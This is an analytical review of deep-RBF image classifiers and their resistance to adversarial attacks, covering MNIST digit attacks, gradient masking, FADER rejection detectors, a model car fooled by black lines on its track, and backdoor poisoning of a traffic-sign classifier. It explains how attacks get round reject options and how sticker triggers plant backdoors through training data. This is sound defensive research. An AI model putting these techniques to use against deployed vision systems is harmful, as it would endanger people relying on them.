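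Deep networks made of ReLU units behave almost linearly over short distances. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore proposed the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that treats the network as linear around the image. With ε = 0.25, the attack raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier on MNIST to 99.9%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes.

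A shallow RBF network working directly on pixels misclassified 55.4% of the digits under the same attack. Its average confidence was 1.2% on the mistakes and 60.6% on unaltered digits, so a threshold could have rejected most of the mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues call RBF networks "naturally immune" to adversarial examples in this limited sense. An RBF unit responds strongly only near its centre, so to cause a confident mistake, an attacker has to move the image close to the centre of another class. In pixel space, that means making the image look like that class.

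Goodfellow and colleagues also tried to train deep RBF networks, but every model that resisted the attack had a high error rate on its training data. The SoftML loss made such networks trainable, but the argument about pixels still does not apply to them, because a small change in the pixels can change the features a lot. The 2014 paper warns that distance between convolutional features is a flawed measure of visual similarity, because two images that look identical can have the features of different classes. The distance layer limits which features a successful adversarial example can have, but the feature extractor determines how much the pixels must change to produce them.

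### The attacks on 100 digits

Habib Zadeh and colleagues attacked the first 100 MNIST test images with Foolbox, a library of standard attacks, at its default settings. They tried to turn each image into each of the nine wrong digits, for 900 targets in total. An attack succeeded only if the network accepted the altered image and gave it the target label. The distance networks used p = 1 and l = 2, the most accurate variant. The researchers set the rejection limits of these networks so that accuracy on unaltered digits fell to either 98% or 95%. Some of the networks trained on clean images and others on images with random noise of standard deviation 0.2.

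The table gives the average number of targets, out of nine, on which each attack succeeded. The gradient attack follows the gradient itself, while the other two use only its signs. Distortion is the root-mean-square change per pixel in the successful images, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Network | One-step attack | Gradient attack | Iterative attack | Distortion, iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
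| SoftML, 98%, no noise | 0.97 | 0.73 | 4.86 | 0.169 |
| SoftML, 98%, noise | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.214 |
| SoftML, 95%, no noise | 0.65 | 0.45 | 1.41 | 0.186 |
| SoftML, 95%, noise | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.278 |
| LeNet-5's loss, 98%, no noise | 1.80 | 1.41 | 2.15 | 0.127 |
| LeNet-5's loss, 98%, noise | 1.63 | 1.12 | 1.10 | 0.149 |
| Softmax, no noise | 1.80 | 0.66 | 1.03 | 0.050 |
| Softmax, noise | 2.18 | 1.32 | 1.16 | 0.102 |

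The SoftML networks resisted the one-step attack better than softmax did. Among networks trained without noise, though, softmax better resisted the iterative attack, which takes many small steps. At 98% accuracy, the iterative attack fooled the SoftML network on an average of 4.86 of nine targets per image, compared with 1.03 for softmax, but the changes that fooled SoftML were more than three times as large. The tests set no common limit on distortion, so these counts don't show which network is easier to fool with a change of a given size.

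With training noise, the SoftML network was fooled on 0.96 targets at 98% accuracy and 0.09 at 95%. Softmax did slightly worse with the noise under all three attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly found that their deeper network still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples after training with random noise. The SoftML loss may explain the difference. It keeps pulling together the features of noisy copies, so the feature extractor learns to ignore small changes, whereas cross-entropy has almost no gradient left once the network classifies an example correctly and with confidence.

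Habib Zadeh and colleagues conclude that deep-RBF networks are much more resistant than softmax networks, especially to the one-step and iterative attacks. For the iterative attack, the number of fooled targets supports this conclusion only when the networks were trained with noise, and the deep-RBF networks' advantage is small at 98% accuracy.

The softmax network also had no reject option. On the images that fooled it, its confidence in the wrong digit was on average about half its usual confidence in the right one. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would probably have rejected many of these images too. The comparison therefore mixes the benefit of the distance layer with the benefit of having any reject option.

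For the SoftML network at 98% without noise, the corresponding ratio under the one-step attack was about 10¹¹⁷. This number exaggerates how little support the adversarial images had, because the outputs are exponentials of distances. A shortfall of 270 units, about half the margin (λ = 550), is enough to produce it. Under the iterative attack, the same network's ratio was about 11,000, a shortfall of only 9 units, so at least one altered image must have matched its wrong class almost as well as genuine digits match theirs.

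### The slower attack that usually succeeded

L-BFGS is a general optimisation method. As an attack, it searches for a small change that produces the target label, and it takes much more computation than the one-step method. Habib Zadeh and colleagues acknowledge that it often succeeded against their networks. Their published percentages for two networks trained without noise, a softmax network and a distance network with the ML loss at 95% accuracy, fit whole numbers of images out of 900. This suggests that the attack succeeded on all 900 targets for both.

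The average distortion was 0.063 for that ML network and 0.049 for softmax. With noise added in training, the averages were 0.108 and 0.075, respectively. The attacker therefore had to change the image about 30% to 45% more to fool the distance networks than the softmax networks, a modest gain.

The gain was larger when the attack started from 200 images of random noise. An average distortion of 0.010 made the softmax network trained with noise give the desired label, while the ML network at 98% accuracy required 0.089. This test is more relevant to unfamiliar inputs because the starting images belong to no class.

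Habib Zadeh and colleagues add that many of the images L-BFGS produced for the distance network look somewhat like the target digit, and some might fool a person. If so, some of the attack's successes are not mistakes by the network. They show altered images as evidence but did not ask people to classify them.

### Weak attacks and missing gradients

An attack can fail because the network is robust or because the attack is poor. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences, all from a leading machine-learning conference, that supposedly withstood an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on gradient masking, in which the network still has adversarial examples but its gradients are of no use in finding them. Attacks adapted to each defence broke six of these seven completely and the other partially.

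One of the warning signs the study lists is a one-step attack that succeeds more often than an iterative attack, since many small steps with full access should do at least as well as one big step. In the main comparison by Habib Zadeh and colleagues, the one-step attack did better in six of the 14 combinations of network, threshold and training noise, including both softmax networks. A standard softmax network has no special mechanism that would mask its gradients, so the iterative attack was probably weak. It succeeded on almost exactly one target per image, which would make sense if it pushed each image away from the correct class without steering it towards the chosen target.

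Another warning sign is that images made for a different network work better than a direct attack. Habib Zadeh and colleagues made one-step images for the noise-trained softmax network, and about 108 of them fooled the ML network trained without noise, which had 98% accuracy. The direct one-step attack on the ML network succeeded on 79 targets. The two counts may not be strictly comparable, because a transferred image could count as an error even if the network didn't assign it the original target label.

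Adversarial images usually transferred less well to distance networks. The ML network with training noise at 98% accuracy misclassified 4.4% of the one-step images made for the softmax network without noise, and it rejected another 50%. This result is relevant to attackers who have no access to the target network and must practise on a substitute, but much less relevant to those who can obtain a copy of the car's software.

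The iterative attack fooled the ML network with 95% accuracy and no training noise on about 109 of 900 targets, with an average distortion of 0.178. L-BFGS apparently fooled the same network on all 900, with an average distortion of 0.063. Most of the network's apparent resistance to the iterative attack was therefore due to the attack's weakness.

Even L-BFGS did not find the smallest possible changes at the 98% setting. Any image that passes the reject rule at 95% also passes the looser rule at 98%, so the smallest successful change can't be larger at 98%. Yet the average distortion for the ML network was 0.072 at 98% and 0.063 at 95%.

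RBF units themselves can also mask gradients. *A Kernelized Manifold Mapping* (2019), which adds RBF layers to convolutional networks, points out that a small change has less effect on a Gaussian unit the further the input is from the unit's centre. This makes the unit stable, but it also leaves an attack with almost no gradient to follow. In the 2018 networks, an output of 10⁻¹¹⁷ rounds to zero in the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use, and so does its gradient. The distances used to compute the outputs still have gradients, so a serious test should attack the distances.

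### Attacks that take the reject rule into account

When a network has a reject option, an attack can also fail because the network rejects the altered image. In a second set of tests, Habib Zadeh and colleagues used untargeted attacks, which only lower the score of the correct class. The network rejected most of the altered images, and the group counted these as failed attacks. An attacker who knew about the reject rule would have kept searching for an image that the network accepts and assigns to a wrong class.

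Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2020) argue in *FADER* that a fair test needs an attack designed to account for rejection. Their attack lowers the score of the correct class and raises the score of the strongest wrong class, while ignoring the reject class. The attack objective in *Deep neural rejection against adversarial examples* likewise steers away from the reject region. Crecchi and colleagues also increase the permitted distortion step by step. They expect accuracy to fall to zero eventually, because an attacker allowed unlimited changes could replace the image with one from another class. If accuracy stays above zero, the attack is failing and the test overestimates the defence.

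The attack also has to be repeated whenever the threshold changes. When the threshold of the ML network trained without noise was tightened from the 98% accuracy setting to the 95% setting, the network rejected 71.5% of the L-BFGS images that had fooled it before. But a new attack on the stricter setting apparently succeeded on every target.

### FADER's smaller detectors

FADER, short for Fast Adversarial Example Rejection, uses RBF networks to make existing detectors cheaper. One of these, Neural Reject, takes the features just before a trained network's softmax and compares them with stored training examples. Deep Neural Rejection does the same at three layers and combines the results with a further classifier. Both use support vector machines, whose training procedure decides how many examples to store. Crecchi and colleagues replaced these with small RBF networks that compute, for each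 class,

s(z) = Σ_i w_i · exp(−‖z − z_i‖² / g_i) + b,

where z is the feature vector, z_i a prototype, g_i its width, w_i its weight and b a constant. In the original detectors, the prototypes are training examples and all have the same width. In FADER, the engineer fixes the number of prototypes, and training adjusts their positions, widths and weights together.

FADER falls between a separate monitor and a deep-RBF network. It leaves the feature extractor unchanged, so an engineer can add it to a network already in service. The detector's class scores replace the original network's prediction and are also used to reject inputs. But FADER doesn't train the feature extractor to form tight clusters around the prototypes, whereas SoftML does.

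Crecchi and colleagues tested the detectors on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained each detector on 10,000 images, tested it on 1,000 others and averaged the results of five runs. Each prototype total in the table is the sum of the prototypes in the detector's parts, because three of the published totals don't match those sums.

| Detector | MNIST prototypes | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 prototypes | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
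|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Reject | 736 | 98.4% | 5,257 | 91.5% |
| Neural Reject with FADER | 10 | 98.5% | 100 | 91.1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 14,567 | 96.1% | 25,555 | 91.3% |
| Deep Neural Rejection with FADER | 560 | 98.9% | 1,000 | 89.2% |

One prototype per class was enough for MNIST, as in a deep-RBF network, while CIFAR-10 needed ten. This reduced the number of prototypes in Neural Reject by factors of about 74 and 53, respectively. The whole system will speed up by less, because the image still has to pass through the original network. Crecchi and colleagues report no loss of performance, but the larger detector lost about two percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10.

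Every threshold was set to reject 10% of unaltered images, so the MNIST accuracies above 90% are possible only if those rejections aren't counted as errors. A car would need a much looser threshold to avoid constant false alarms, but that would also let more of an attacker's images through.

Under the attack designed to evade rejection, all the detectors lost accuracy more slowly than the undefended network as distortion grew. The FADER versions performed about as well as the originals with much less computation. On MNIST, the largest permitted change was equivalent to a root-mean-square distortion of 0.18, similar to that of the 2018 iterative attack on the SoftML networks. Crecchi and colleagues found no clear gain in robustness from learning the prototypes.

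Their attack on Deep Neural Rejection was also hindered by masked gradients. The search often got stuck inside reject regions, where the gradient was close to zero. They overcame this by computing the gradient on a smoother version of the detector. Without that step, the detector would have looked more robust than it was. The default attacks could overstate the robustness of deep-RBF networks in the same way.

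Crecchi and colleagues count a rejected adversarial image as a correct result, so their accuracy curves combine correct classifications with rejections. Accuracy rose at first under small distortions because slightly altered images fell into empty regions between the classes, where the detectors rejected them. Larger distortions moved the images into a wrong class, where the detectors could no longer identify them by distance. If a car stops when it rejects an image, rejecting slightly altered images keeps it from acting on a wrong prediction, but also lets an attacker stop it with only a small change.

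### Larger networks and newer defences

Digits are an easy test, and Habib Zadeh and colleagues said that their method still needed trials on harder images with larger networks. In *Enhancing the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Against Security Threats*, Burruss (2020) built a deep-RBF version of InceptionV3, a large image classifier. This master's-level work was a step towards the later work on the model car.

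Burruss's thesis tests a deep-RBF network against five standard attacks, including the one-step method and several stronger iterative ones. Burruss concludes that deep-RBF networks should replace ordinary classifiers in systems such as cars. But researchers designed all five attacks for classifiers without a reject option, so the strength of this evidence depends on whether the attacks sought wrong answers that the network would accept. The thesis also covers physical anomalies in a driving task and poisoned training data, the two threats that the 2021 paper by Burruss and colleagues focuses on.

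Later work on rejection has made adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence, a central part of testing. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) notes that strong adaptive attacks have broken most proposed defences. It tests its own rejecting classifier, CPR, against such attacks and reports that CPR clearly outperforms earlier methods. It also scores the classifiers under several penalties for rejecting an input, rather than counting every rejection as a full success. CPR can be combined with adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary images. Athalye and colleagues found no masked gradients in the version of adversarial training they examined, but they still list only 47% accuracy for it under attack on CIFAR-10.

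Glazunov's dissertation, *Towards Robust Deep Learning* (2025), instead uses models that describe the data through a small set of hidden variables. It reports that adversarial examples behave like other unfamiliar inputs in these models, and it proposes scores that separate both from familiar inputs. A single reject output can catch both strange images and attacks only if they behave alike in this way. But an attacker who knows how the score is computed can search for an altered image that scores as familiar, just as L-BFGS found altered digits that the distance networks accepted.

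## The model car that stops when the image is unfamiliar

An attacker can fool a steering network by changing the road instead of the pixels in the camera image. Burruss and colleagues laid black lines across the track of a model car called DeepNNCar and compared two steering networks, one with a softmax output and one with an RBF layer. The car left the track in eight of 12 runs with the softmax network and two of 12 with the RBF network. The difference was mostly because the car stopped when the RBF network rejected an image.

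The experiment began in Burruss's master's thesis. The group posted a paper in March 2021, revised it that August, and published it as a six-page paper at the SMARTCOMP 2021 conference. The two posted versions differ in ways that affect how to read the results. Only the March version explains how often the network rejected ordinary images, but one of its tables has swapped columns.

### Two networks for one small car

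DeepNNCar is a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car, a Traxxas Slash, with a Raspberry Pi 3 (a cheap single-board computer) on top. A forward-facing camera records 30 colour images a second, each 320 by 240 pixels. An infrared sensor near a rear wheel measures the car's speed from how fast the wheel turns.

The group drove the car by hand and recorded 6,000 images together with the steering and speed signals. At the camera's full rate, that is 200 seconds of driving, compared with the 72 hours that NVIDIA recorded for the original DAVE-II. They split the images at random into 4,200 for training and 900 each for validation and testing. Because the split was random, most test images have a near-duplicate in the training set from a fraction of a second earlier or later, which makes them a weak test. The main results therefore come from 1,028 images that the group collected in two more trips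 around the track, and from the runs with lines.

Both networks keep DAVE-II's five convolutional layers. The softmax network also keeps the fully connected layers and adds ten outputs, one per steering class. The RBF network passes the features from the last convolutional layer through a tanh and directly into ten RBF units. Its prototypes start with random coordinates between −1 and 1. Both networks trained for 150 epochs (passes through the training images), the softmax network with cross-entropy and the RBF network with SoftML.

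The two networks therefore differ in depth and training loss as well as output layer. A softmax network without the fully connected layers would have shown how much the RBF layer contributes, but the group did not include one.

In both versions of the paper, the SoftML formula repeats the correct class's distance where Habib Zadeh and colleagues have the distances of the wrong classes. The car's results are good evidence that this is only a misprint. Training with the printed formula would leave images about 2.1 further than the margin from their own prototypes. If the other classes were further away still, the reject output would be 0.89, and the network would reject most ordinary images at the car's threshold of 0.6. The actual network rejected hardly any. The March version also mixes up the class index in its formulas for the class outputs and the reject output, which suggests careless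 typesetting rather than a different method.

### Steering in steps of six degrees

Burruss and colleagues divided the steering range, from 30° left to 30° right, into ten classes, each 6° wide. Class 0 is the sharpest left turn and class 9 the sharpest right.

If the car steers at the middle of the predicted class, even a correct prediction can be off by 3°. Because the number of classes is even, none is centred on straight ahead, as one of eleven classes would have been. The two middle classes cover 6° to the left and 6° to the right of centre, so on a straight the car can only alternate between steering about 3° left and 3° right.

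The coarse steering steps probably do little harm on DeepNNCar. At the test speed of 0.5 metres per second, the car moves 1.7 centimetres between camera images, so it can correct a small error almost immediately. A full-size car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) could not use the same classes. With a wheelbase of 2.8 metres, turning the front wheels by 3° at that speed would cause a sideways acceleration of about 7.5 m/s², which is close to the limit of ordinary tyres. Keeping the error in sideways acceleration below 0.5 m/s² would require classes about 0.4° wide, or 150 of them over the same range. Engineers could use fewer by making the classes narrow near the centre and wide at the ends.

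More classes would make the network harder to train. Two images of nearly the same bend, one labeled 5.9° and the other 6.1°, belong to different classes, and SoftML pushes each image's features away from the other's prototype. The loss also ignores the order of the classes, so it penalizes features close to a neighboring class's prototype as much as features equally close to the prototype for a sharp turn in the opposite direction.

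Burruss and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the number of classes means balancing control against detection. They say that many classes give finer control and more sensitive detection, but they expect this sensitivity to cause more false negatives, although greater sensitivity would normally cause more false alarms. They report results only for ten classes. It is also unclear how much the conversion to classes reduced performance, because the runs compared two classifiers and did not include the continuous version of DAVE-II.

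### The black lines

Boloor, He and colleagues introduced the line attack in *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019). In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, they painted black lines on the road in front of a car with an end-to-end controller. The network treated the lines as a curb and steered left. The attack worked best on right turns, where steering left takes the car off the road, and worst on straight roads.

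In a longer paper, *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), the group looked for stronger line patterns and added "hijacking" attacks, in which the lines lead the car along a path the attacker chooses. Burruss and colleagues cite this paper for their experiment but used the simple form of the attack. This form is a black-box attack because the attacker needs no access to the network, only a pattern known to confuse similar networks.

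The group placed lines at various angles at four spots on DeepNNCar's track: a left bend, a straight before a left bend, a right bend, and a straight before a right bend. The softmax network always responded with a sharp left turn (class 0 or 1), even where the line led to the right. This matches what Boloor and colleagues saw in the simulator.

If Boloor and colleagues are right about the cause, the attack is hard for a distance layer to detect, because the features of a line mistaken for a curb could lie close to the prototype for a sharp left turn. The layer can detect the line only if the resemblance is partial, so that the features move towards the wrong class without reaching it.

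### 908 ordinary images and 120 with lines

Of the 1,028 images from the two extra trips, 908 show the ordinary track and 120 show a line. Burruss and colleagues give this split only in the March version. In the August version, they describe all 1,028 images as attacked, which can't be right, because they needed ordinary images to measure false alarms.

At 30 images a second, the 120 line images are four seconds of video. Many of them must be almost identical, so they provide much less evidence than 120 independent photographs would.

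The group counted a prediction as a failure if it was more than one class away from the correct steering. For the RBF network, it counted only if the network also failed to reject the image. They chose this criterion because, they say, neither network was ever more than one class off on the ordinary images, even ignoring rejection. But their confusion matrix, a table of predicted against correct classes, has an entry of 0.01 for the RBF network two classes from the diagonal, which probably represents a single image.

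The same tables show that the RBF network steered a little less accurately than the softmax network. Averaged over the ten classes, a predicted class was exactly right 85% of the time for the softmax network and 78% for the RBF network. The RBF network did worst when it predicted the second-sharpest right turn. That prediction was right only 52% of the time, and when it was wrong, the correct class was usually the next gentler turn. Almost all the errors of both networks were off by one class. The accuracy gap is larger than on MNIST, where the best distance network matched softmax, and it may come from the missing fully connected layers as much as from the RBF layer.

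The paper reports that the softmax network put "50% of the images" with lines into a wrong class. This presumably means about 60 of the 120 line images, since the network had no failures on the 908 ordinary images. A network that always turns sharply left at a line would be expected to fail about that often, because two of the four lines were in or just before a left bend, where turning left may have been close enough to correct. The failure rate would then depend on where the lines were as well as on how badly they affected the network's predictions, and it might have been close to 100% if all four lines had been near right bends.

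The RBF network had no failures on the line images. This does not mean it rejected all of them.

### Why the threshold removes most false alarms

Without a threshold, the RBF network rejected 25% of the ordinary images, or about 227 of 908. At 30 images a second, that would be more than seven false alarms every second, and the car would barely move. Burruss and colleagues suggest that augmented training data, a larger model or better training settings could reduce the rate. They also found a quicker solution, rejecting an image only if the reject output reached γ = 0.6.

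The 25% comes from the largest-output rule, which rejects an image once its nearest distance exceeds about λ/2. The fixed threshold accepts an image until that distance is somewhat above λ. Unless λ is very close to zero, the largest-output rule also rejects every image the fixed threshold rejects, so switching to the fixed threshold can only reduce false alarms.

Two other results in the March version imply that the threshold reduced false alarms from 227 to about four among the 908 ordinary images, a rate of 0.4%. With the threshold, the network caught 109 of the 120 line images (90.83%), and its precision was 96.4%. The March version says at one point that the group did not use the threshold for the recorded images, but these results must include it. With 227 false alarms, the precision could not have been above 35%, even if the network had caught every line.

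So about 220 ordinary images were further than roughly λ/2 from every prototype, but not far enough to reach the rejection threshold. SoftML is supposed to pull familiar images very close to their prototypes, but it did not come close to doing so for a quarter of the images. The March version does not give λ, so we can't tell how large these distances were. λ was at least within the range that the tanh features allow, since the reject output exceeded 0.6 on most line images.

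The steering classes may explain some of the loose fit. An image on the border between two classes resembles training images of both, so the feature extractor will probably put it somewhere between the two prototypes. Halfway between them, the squared distance to each is a quarter of the squared distance between the prototypes. The largest-output rule rejects the halfway image if the prototypes are more than 2λ apart in squared distance, whereas the fixed threshold rejects it only if they are more than about 4λ apart. Such an image is ambiguous but familiar, and either class would steer the car well enough. Burruss and colleagues did not check whether the rejected images were near class borders, though they could have compared the reject output with the recorded steering angles.

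The threshold let 11 line images through. The RBF network had no failures, so its steering on these 11 must have been within one class of correct. The line may have been far away or at the edge of the picture in some of them, in which case accepting the image was reasonable.

These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the group chose γ after looking at the reject outputs of the same 1,028 images, including those with lines. A fairer procedure would have set γ on the 900 validation images, which contain no lines, and then measured detection on the new recordings. Burruss and colleagues mention, as future work, combining the reject output with conformal prediction, which compares a new image's score with the scores of familiar images set aside earlier. If only 2 of 900 familiar images have a higher reject output than the new one, the new image is more unusual than nearly all of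 them. The threshold would then correspond to a chosen false alarm rate, which γ = 0.6 does not.

### Twelve runs with each network

For the live test, the car approached the lines at a constant 0.5 metres per second. Whenever the RBF network's reject output exceeded 0.6, the software briefly commanded reverse to stop the car. The softmax network had no way to stop it. The outcomes were:

| Outcome | RBF network | Softmax network |
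|---|---|---|
| Left the track | 2 | 8 |
| Got through | 3 | 4 |
| Stopped | 7 | not available |

The table in the March version has its two column headings swapped, so the softmax network appears to have made the seven stops. The August version corrects this. The order shown here is also the only one that fits the March text, which says that the RBF network kept the car on the track in 10 of 12 runs.

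Each network had only twelve runs, so the estimates are imprecise. The RBF network left the track in two runs and the softmax network in eight. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.04, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur in about 4% of such experiments if both networks were equally likely to leave the track. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of leaving the track is 2% to 48% for the RBF network and 35% to 90% for the softmax network. The evidence favours the RBF network, but the improvement could be anywhere from small to very large. The test also treats the runs as independent, although they shared one track and four line positions.

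The RBF network got past the lines three times and the softmax network four, so the RBF network's benefit came from its stops. A softmax network that was allowed to stop might have had some of the same benefit. The group could have tested this by stopping the car whenever the softmax confidence fell below some limit. They cite earlier work in which networks misclassified strange images with high confidence. A confidence limit would be useless if the same happened here, but they don't report the softmax network's confidence on the line images.

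The car also stopped in only seven of the 12 runs, fewer than the results on recorded images would suggest. The RBF network caught 91% of individual line images, and a car driving slowly towards a line sees it in many images. If the network had an independent 91% chance of catching the line in each, three images would be enough to catch it more than 99.9% of the time. In the two runs where the car left the track, the network may have rejected an image too late. In the three runs where the car got through, it apparently drove over or past the line without the reject output ever exceeding 0.6.

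The most likely reason is that images of the same line resemble one another, so the network tends to catch nearly all of them or nearly none. If a line's angle happens to produce familiar features, the network would miss it throughout the car's approach. The threshold may also have suited the recorded lines better than those in the live runs. Burruss's thesis says that a deep-RBF version of DAVE-II can "reliably detect" such anomalies. That is a fair description of the results on single images, but the car stopped in only seven of 12 runs, which most engineers would not call reliable.

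Some of the seven stops might have been false alarms. A stop before the car reached the line would count as a success in the table, and the paper does not say where the car stopped. It also reports no runs on a track without lines, which would have shown how often the car stopped for no reason.

### What stopping solves

For a slow model car on an empty track, stopping is almost always better than leaving the track. To compare the networks more generally, suppose leaving the track has a penalty of 1 and stopping has a penalty of c. Over the 12 runs, the softmax network's total penalty is 8 and the RBF network's is 2 + 7c. On these results, the RBF network does better if c is below 6/7, meaning that a stop is less than about 86% as bad as leaving the track.

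This counts only runs with a line on the track, and most driving has none. If c is 0.1, the RBF network's advantage is about 0.44 per run with a line, which outweighs four false stops. The recorded images produced about four false alarms in roughly 30 seconds of ordinary driving, which would mean one stop if they were consecutive and four if they were spread out. The RBF network would therefore be worth using only if the car met a line at least every two minutes or so in the first case, or about every half minute in the second. The true rate of false stops may be lower, since three live runs finished without any stop, and the Raspberry Pi may not have processed every camera image.

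To reduce false stops, the controller could simply wait for several rejected images in a row before stopping. Waiting for three images takes a tenth of a second, in which DeepNNCar moves five centimetres and a car at 20 metres per second moves two metres. The delay seems acceptable in both cases, but waiting would prevent only isolated false alarms. If a shadow makes the network reject a familiar stretch of track, it will probably reject the next few images as well.

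On a public road, the risk of stopping depends on where the car is. Stopping in a car park carries little risk, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway can cause the crash that the stop was meant to prevent. Rejecting an image also doesn't determine what the car should do next. After the stop, the next image is just as unfamiliar, so the car can't continue without a person or a second controller.

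Burruss and colleagues suggest using the reject output to choose between controllers. Members of the group had already worked on this with DeepNNCar, using a simplex design, which pairs a learned controller with a simpler one whose behaviour is easier to verify. The simpler controller takes over when the learned one can't be trusted. With such a fallback, a false alarm would mean a few seconds of slower or clumsier driving instead of a stop, so the car could tolerate many more false alarms. But the fallback must not share the learned controller's weakness. A simple lane finder that looks for dark or light edges in the same camera image might also mistake a black line for the edge of the track.

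### Conditions the car did not meet

The paper's title refers to anomaly detection in general, but the only anomaly tested on the car was a black line. Burruss and colleagues list changes in brightness and occlusion (something blocking part of the view) as future work. They also did not test rain, fog, snow, other tracks, higher speeds or a full-size vehicle. The group had previously used an autoencoder to detect high brightness and heavy rain in driving images, so it knew how to create such tests.

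Good results on lines don't guarantee good results on darkness or glare. A line adds a strong edge, which convolutional layers pick up easily, whereas a dark or washed-out image has weaker edges. If such images produce short feature vectors, as the degraded images that Kang and colleagues studied did, their features may lie in the middle of the space, at similar distances from all ten prototypes. The fixed threshold is most lenient there, so the network might accept a nearly black image and steer on it.

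The lines were also a mild test compared with other attacks. *Finding Physical Adversarial Examples for Autonomous Driving* describes GradOpt (2020), a method for designing stronger ones. It uses a differentiable formula to insert a painted pattern into recorded road images, so an attacker with a copy of the network can calculate how to change the pattern to push the steering further off course. In 40 driving scenarios in CARLA, GradOpt found more effective patterns than the earlier search by Boloor and colleagues and needed far fewer simulated drives. The study measured effectiveness by how far the car strayed from its normal path and by CARLA's penalty points, which range from 2 for a lane violation to 9 for hitting a pedestrian.

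The same calculation could include the reject output. An attacker would look for a pattern that turns the car left while keeping the features close to the prototype for a left turn. Such a pattern may be hard to find, since it has to work from many distances and angles as the car approaches. But the three runs in which DeepNNCar crossed a line without stopping suggest that some ordinary lines pass as familiar. Burruss and colleagues did not search for lines that would do this and also make the car steer wrongly.

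Most of the group's other work on unfamiliar images looks for them in the latent space of an autoencoder, the compressed description from which it rebuilds its input. *Shreyas Ramakrishna's Publications*, an undated list on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, includes these papers alongside the deep-RBF paper. The autoencoder detectors are separate monitors, so the steering stays continuous.

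## The traffic-sign classifier trained on poisoned data

The black lines on DeepNNCar's track caused prediction errors in a network trained on unaltered recordings. Through data poisoning, an attacker who can alter the training data can create such a weakness instead of searching for one. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small mark, the trigger, to some training images and gives them all the same false label. A network trained on these images behaves normally on images without the trigger but predicts the attacker's label on images that contain it.

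Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, give the example of training images that show stop signs with a sticker, mislabeled as speed limits. Ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor, since the test images have no stickers. The attacker can also choose a convenient trigger, whereas an attacker at run time has to find a change that works on a particular network or image. But the attacker needs access to the training data, which is realistic when a company buys its images or pays crowd workers to label them.

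Burruss and colleagues tested whether an RBF layer makes a backdoor harder to insert, and whether the distances can identify the poisoned images afterwards.

### A yellow note and an 80 km/h label

The experiment used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which contains photographs of road signs in 43 classes. *Evaluating the Reliability of CNN Models on Classifying Traffic and Road Signs* (2023), which uses the same benchmark, reports 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images. Some classes have more than 2,500 images, while others have fewer than 500.

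The group poisoned the training set by picking random images from outside the 80 km/h class, drawing a yellow square like a sticky note at a random place on each, and changing the label to 80 km/h. Because the square's position varied, the network had to learn to recognise the square itself rather than a few pixels in a fixed corner.

The group trained two versions of ResNet20, an image classifier with 20 convolutional layers, for 150 epochs each. They trained one with a softmax output layer and cross-entropy loss. For the other, they replaced the final fully connected layer with a tanh and an RBF layer and used the SoftML loss. This comparison is fairer than the one on the car, where the RBF network also had several layers removed, but the two versions still differ in the tanh and the loss as well as the output layer.

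The group tested the network on 11,430 ordinary images and 1,200 with a note. The total of 12,630 matches the size of the standard test set, so the group presumably pasted notes onto part of that set. An attack succeeded if the network labelled the signs with notes as 80 km/h while still classifying ordinary signs correctly. The paper does not state whether the RBF network could also reject a sign, an ability that would have counted in its favour.

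### How many poisoned images the attack needed

The attack on the softmax network succeeded more than 30% of the time at a poisoning level of 5%, and 90% of the time at 35%. Against the RBF network, the attack's success rate was negligible at a poisoning level of 35% and reached 30% only at 53%. By a poisoning level of 70%, the attack was effective against both networks.

These percentages are probably shares of the images in one class of signs. The March version of the paper mostly calls them shares of "the class data", and its graph marks the levels 9, 17, 35, 52 and 70%. These match the five stated set sizes if the class has about 2,050 images, which is plausible. The August version describes the percentages as shares of the whole training set, but 35% of that would be about 13,700 images, and the largest poisoned set with a stated size has only 1,434, or 3.7% of the training set.

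| Poisoned images | Level in the graph | Share of the training set | Share of images labeled 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 179 | 9% | 0.5% | 8% |
| 358 | 17% | 0.9% | 15% |
| 717 | 35% | 1.8% | 26% |
| 1,075 | 52% | 2.7% | 34% |
| 1,434 | 70% | 3.7% | 41% |

The last column assumes that the 2,050 images are the genuine 80 km/h signs and that the attacker adds the poisoned images to them. The paper is also inconsistent about this base number, because a later passage gives 1,075 images as 43% and 1,434 as 58%, which implies a base of about 2,500. With that base, the last two shares in the column would be about 30% and 36%.

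On either base, the attacker needed far fewer images than the August version suggests. About 100 poisoned images, or 0.25% of the training set, made the softmax network fail on more than 30% of the signs with notes. It took roughly ten times as many to make the RBF network fail that often. The RBF network is therefore harder to poison, but an attacker who controls 4% of the training images can still defeat both networks.

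Burruss and colleagues add that the two networks had similar accuracy on the test data. Similar accuracy matters because a network that learned less overall might also have learned the backdoor less well. But they give no accuracy figures, and the graph they refer to shows attack success on its vertical axis.

The result also comes from one architecture and one trigger. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) found that attack success varied with the architecture, the trigger and the regularisation (extra terms in the loss that restrain what the network learns), so the factor of ten could be quite different for another network.

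### Why a prototype can resist a minority

Burruss and colleagues don't explain why the RBF network resisted the poisoning for longer, but the form of the layer may be the reason. If one feature is 1 when a note is present and 0 otherwise, a softmax layer can give it a very large weight for the 80 km/h class without affecting the scores of genuine 80 km/h signs, where the weight is multiplied by zero. A few poisoned images may then be enough for the note to outweigh everything else in the picture.

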